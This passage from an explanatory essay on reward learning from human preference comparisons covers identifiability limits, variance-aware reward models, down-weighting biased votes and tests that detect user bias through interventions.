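Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns only from anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, will rank answers' average utility wrongly for some population. They also show that when raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often each one beats the others on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count. As in an election under that rule, a rater may be able to get a better result by voting insincerely.

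The learned reward ranks answers correctly by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the information matters enormously to some users and hardly at all to others. Rawat likewise treats pooling different raters as an assumption about social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences. Averaging utilities also requires assuming that one student's 10 and another's −1 are on the same scale, a question Narens and Skyrms's two cookie-eaters had to settle by convention.

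Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a spread of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a public set of comparisons in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The algorithm had no information about which criterion applied to each pair. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which is a sign of hidden context. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the new method, which scored each answer by the low end of its spread, did so 13% of the time but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness.

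Later work has shown that little can be learned about that spread from comparisons alone. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, adding the same number to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor, doesn't change the probability of any vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone don't identify the means and standard deviations, but that they can be identified if raters also judge whether each answer's utility exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of raters say an answer passes the lower one and 50% the higher one. Under a normal distribution, its mean is then 1 and its standard deviation 1. This method also requires assuming that utilities follow a normal distribution and that raters mean the same thing by each threshold.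 If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", their responses will reflect differences in standards as well as tastes.

Anonymous votes on pairs of answers also can't identify the types of rater behind them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that Qin and colleagues proved this, and proved that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. If half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if each rater chose an order at random. Whole rankings would show a developer that B is always in the middle and that the raters form two opposed camps. But they still wouldn't show how much either camp cares, so they would not settle whether to mention the Pell Grant.

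### Giving suspect votes less weight

These remedies collect more information or describe the raters in more detail. Horter and colleagues, whose method lowers β for judgements that look biased, keep the same votes and change how much each one counts. Their formula is

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the vote, θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. The estimate concerns the answer the rater chose, not the question. A question about probability may trap most people, but a rater who avoids the trap keeps a high β, so the method doesn't throw away the most useful votes on hard questions.

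Horter and colleagues trained a model on simulated votes with a varying β. They report that, on the larger of their two test sets, it gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.7% for models trained on the same votes with a fixed β. When the ratio of biased to sound votes rose from 3:1 to 5:1, the score with a varying β fell to 53.5%. On the smaller set, training with a varying β scored 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% with a fixed β, but that set had only 21 questions.

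Almost all the gains came from biases that the judging model could detect. The share of unbiased answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed β for the 21 types of bias on which the model's accuracy was above 85%, and at most one point higher for the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%.

In Xing's terms, this method adjusts β when the error is in η. With any positive β, a vote for A can only raise A's estimated reward, even if the rater chose A purely because of its confident tone. The correct answer has to come from sound votes elsewhere, so the method still assumes that someone or something can tell them from the biased ones. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but defend their method by saying they do so only where decades of psychological experiments have documented irrational choices. That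 defence doesn't cover Bob the smoker or the television watcher, because people disagree about whether their choices are irrational.

### Testing the user for bias

A chatbot or recommendation system can also learn from what its users do later, and it can influence what happens to them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether such a system could detect that a user is biased. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses among options, each with an unknown chance of success, and learns from the results. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate. The system sees only the choices.

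Suppose a diner remembers every good meal correctly but remembers 40% of bad meals as good. They will remember a restaurant that is good half the time as good 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. They will then behave like an unbiased diner in a town where that restaurant really is good 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for a fixed bias of this kind, the two diners' choices have identical probabilities however long the system watches. In simulations with 10,000 histories from each type of diner, several classifiers guessed correctly whether the diner was biased 50% of the time.

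Interventions can identify another bias, confirmation bias. The more confident a user with this bias is in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. In simulations, such users often settled permanently on a poor option, and after 1,000 rounds they had lost 17 times as much value as unbiased users. To detect biased users, the system makes a user's favourite option fail repeatedly. A biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. When the system could also dictate choices during the test, it separated the two types almost completely after 16 rounds. When it had to wait for users to pick the option themselves, it needed 27 rounds but caused about 40% fewer failures for unbiased users.

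Biechy and colleagues make clear that these results don't quite fit together. They proved that watching is useless against the fixed bias, but the intervention can fail there too, because a diner who sometimes remembers good meals as bad, but never the reverse, perceives a forced failure just as an unbiased diner does. The intervention works for confirmation bias, but nobody knows whether watching for longer would have been enough. The simulated bias was also extreme, since the biased user in the main test would perceive the first forced failure as a success more than 99.9% of the time. Weaker biases are harder to detect, and the experiments had no human subjects.

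The remedy assumes that the bias is self-confirming, that the user learns by the rule in the model, and that the system knows the user's starting beliefs. Biechy and colleagues also write that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend consenting participants, low stakes and counter-evidence that the user can verify.

Even a perfect version of the test would rely on the assumption that people want their choices to succeed. A diner who hated good meals and always chose the restaurant they expected to dislike most would react to every forced failure exactly as the unbiased diner does.
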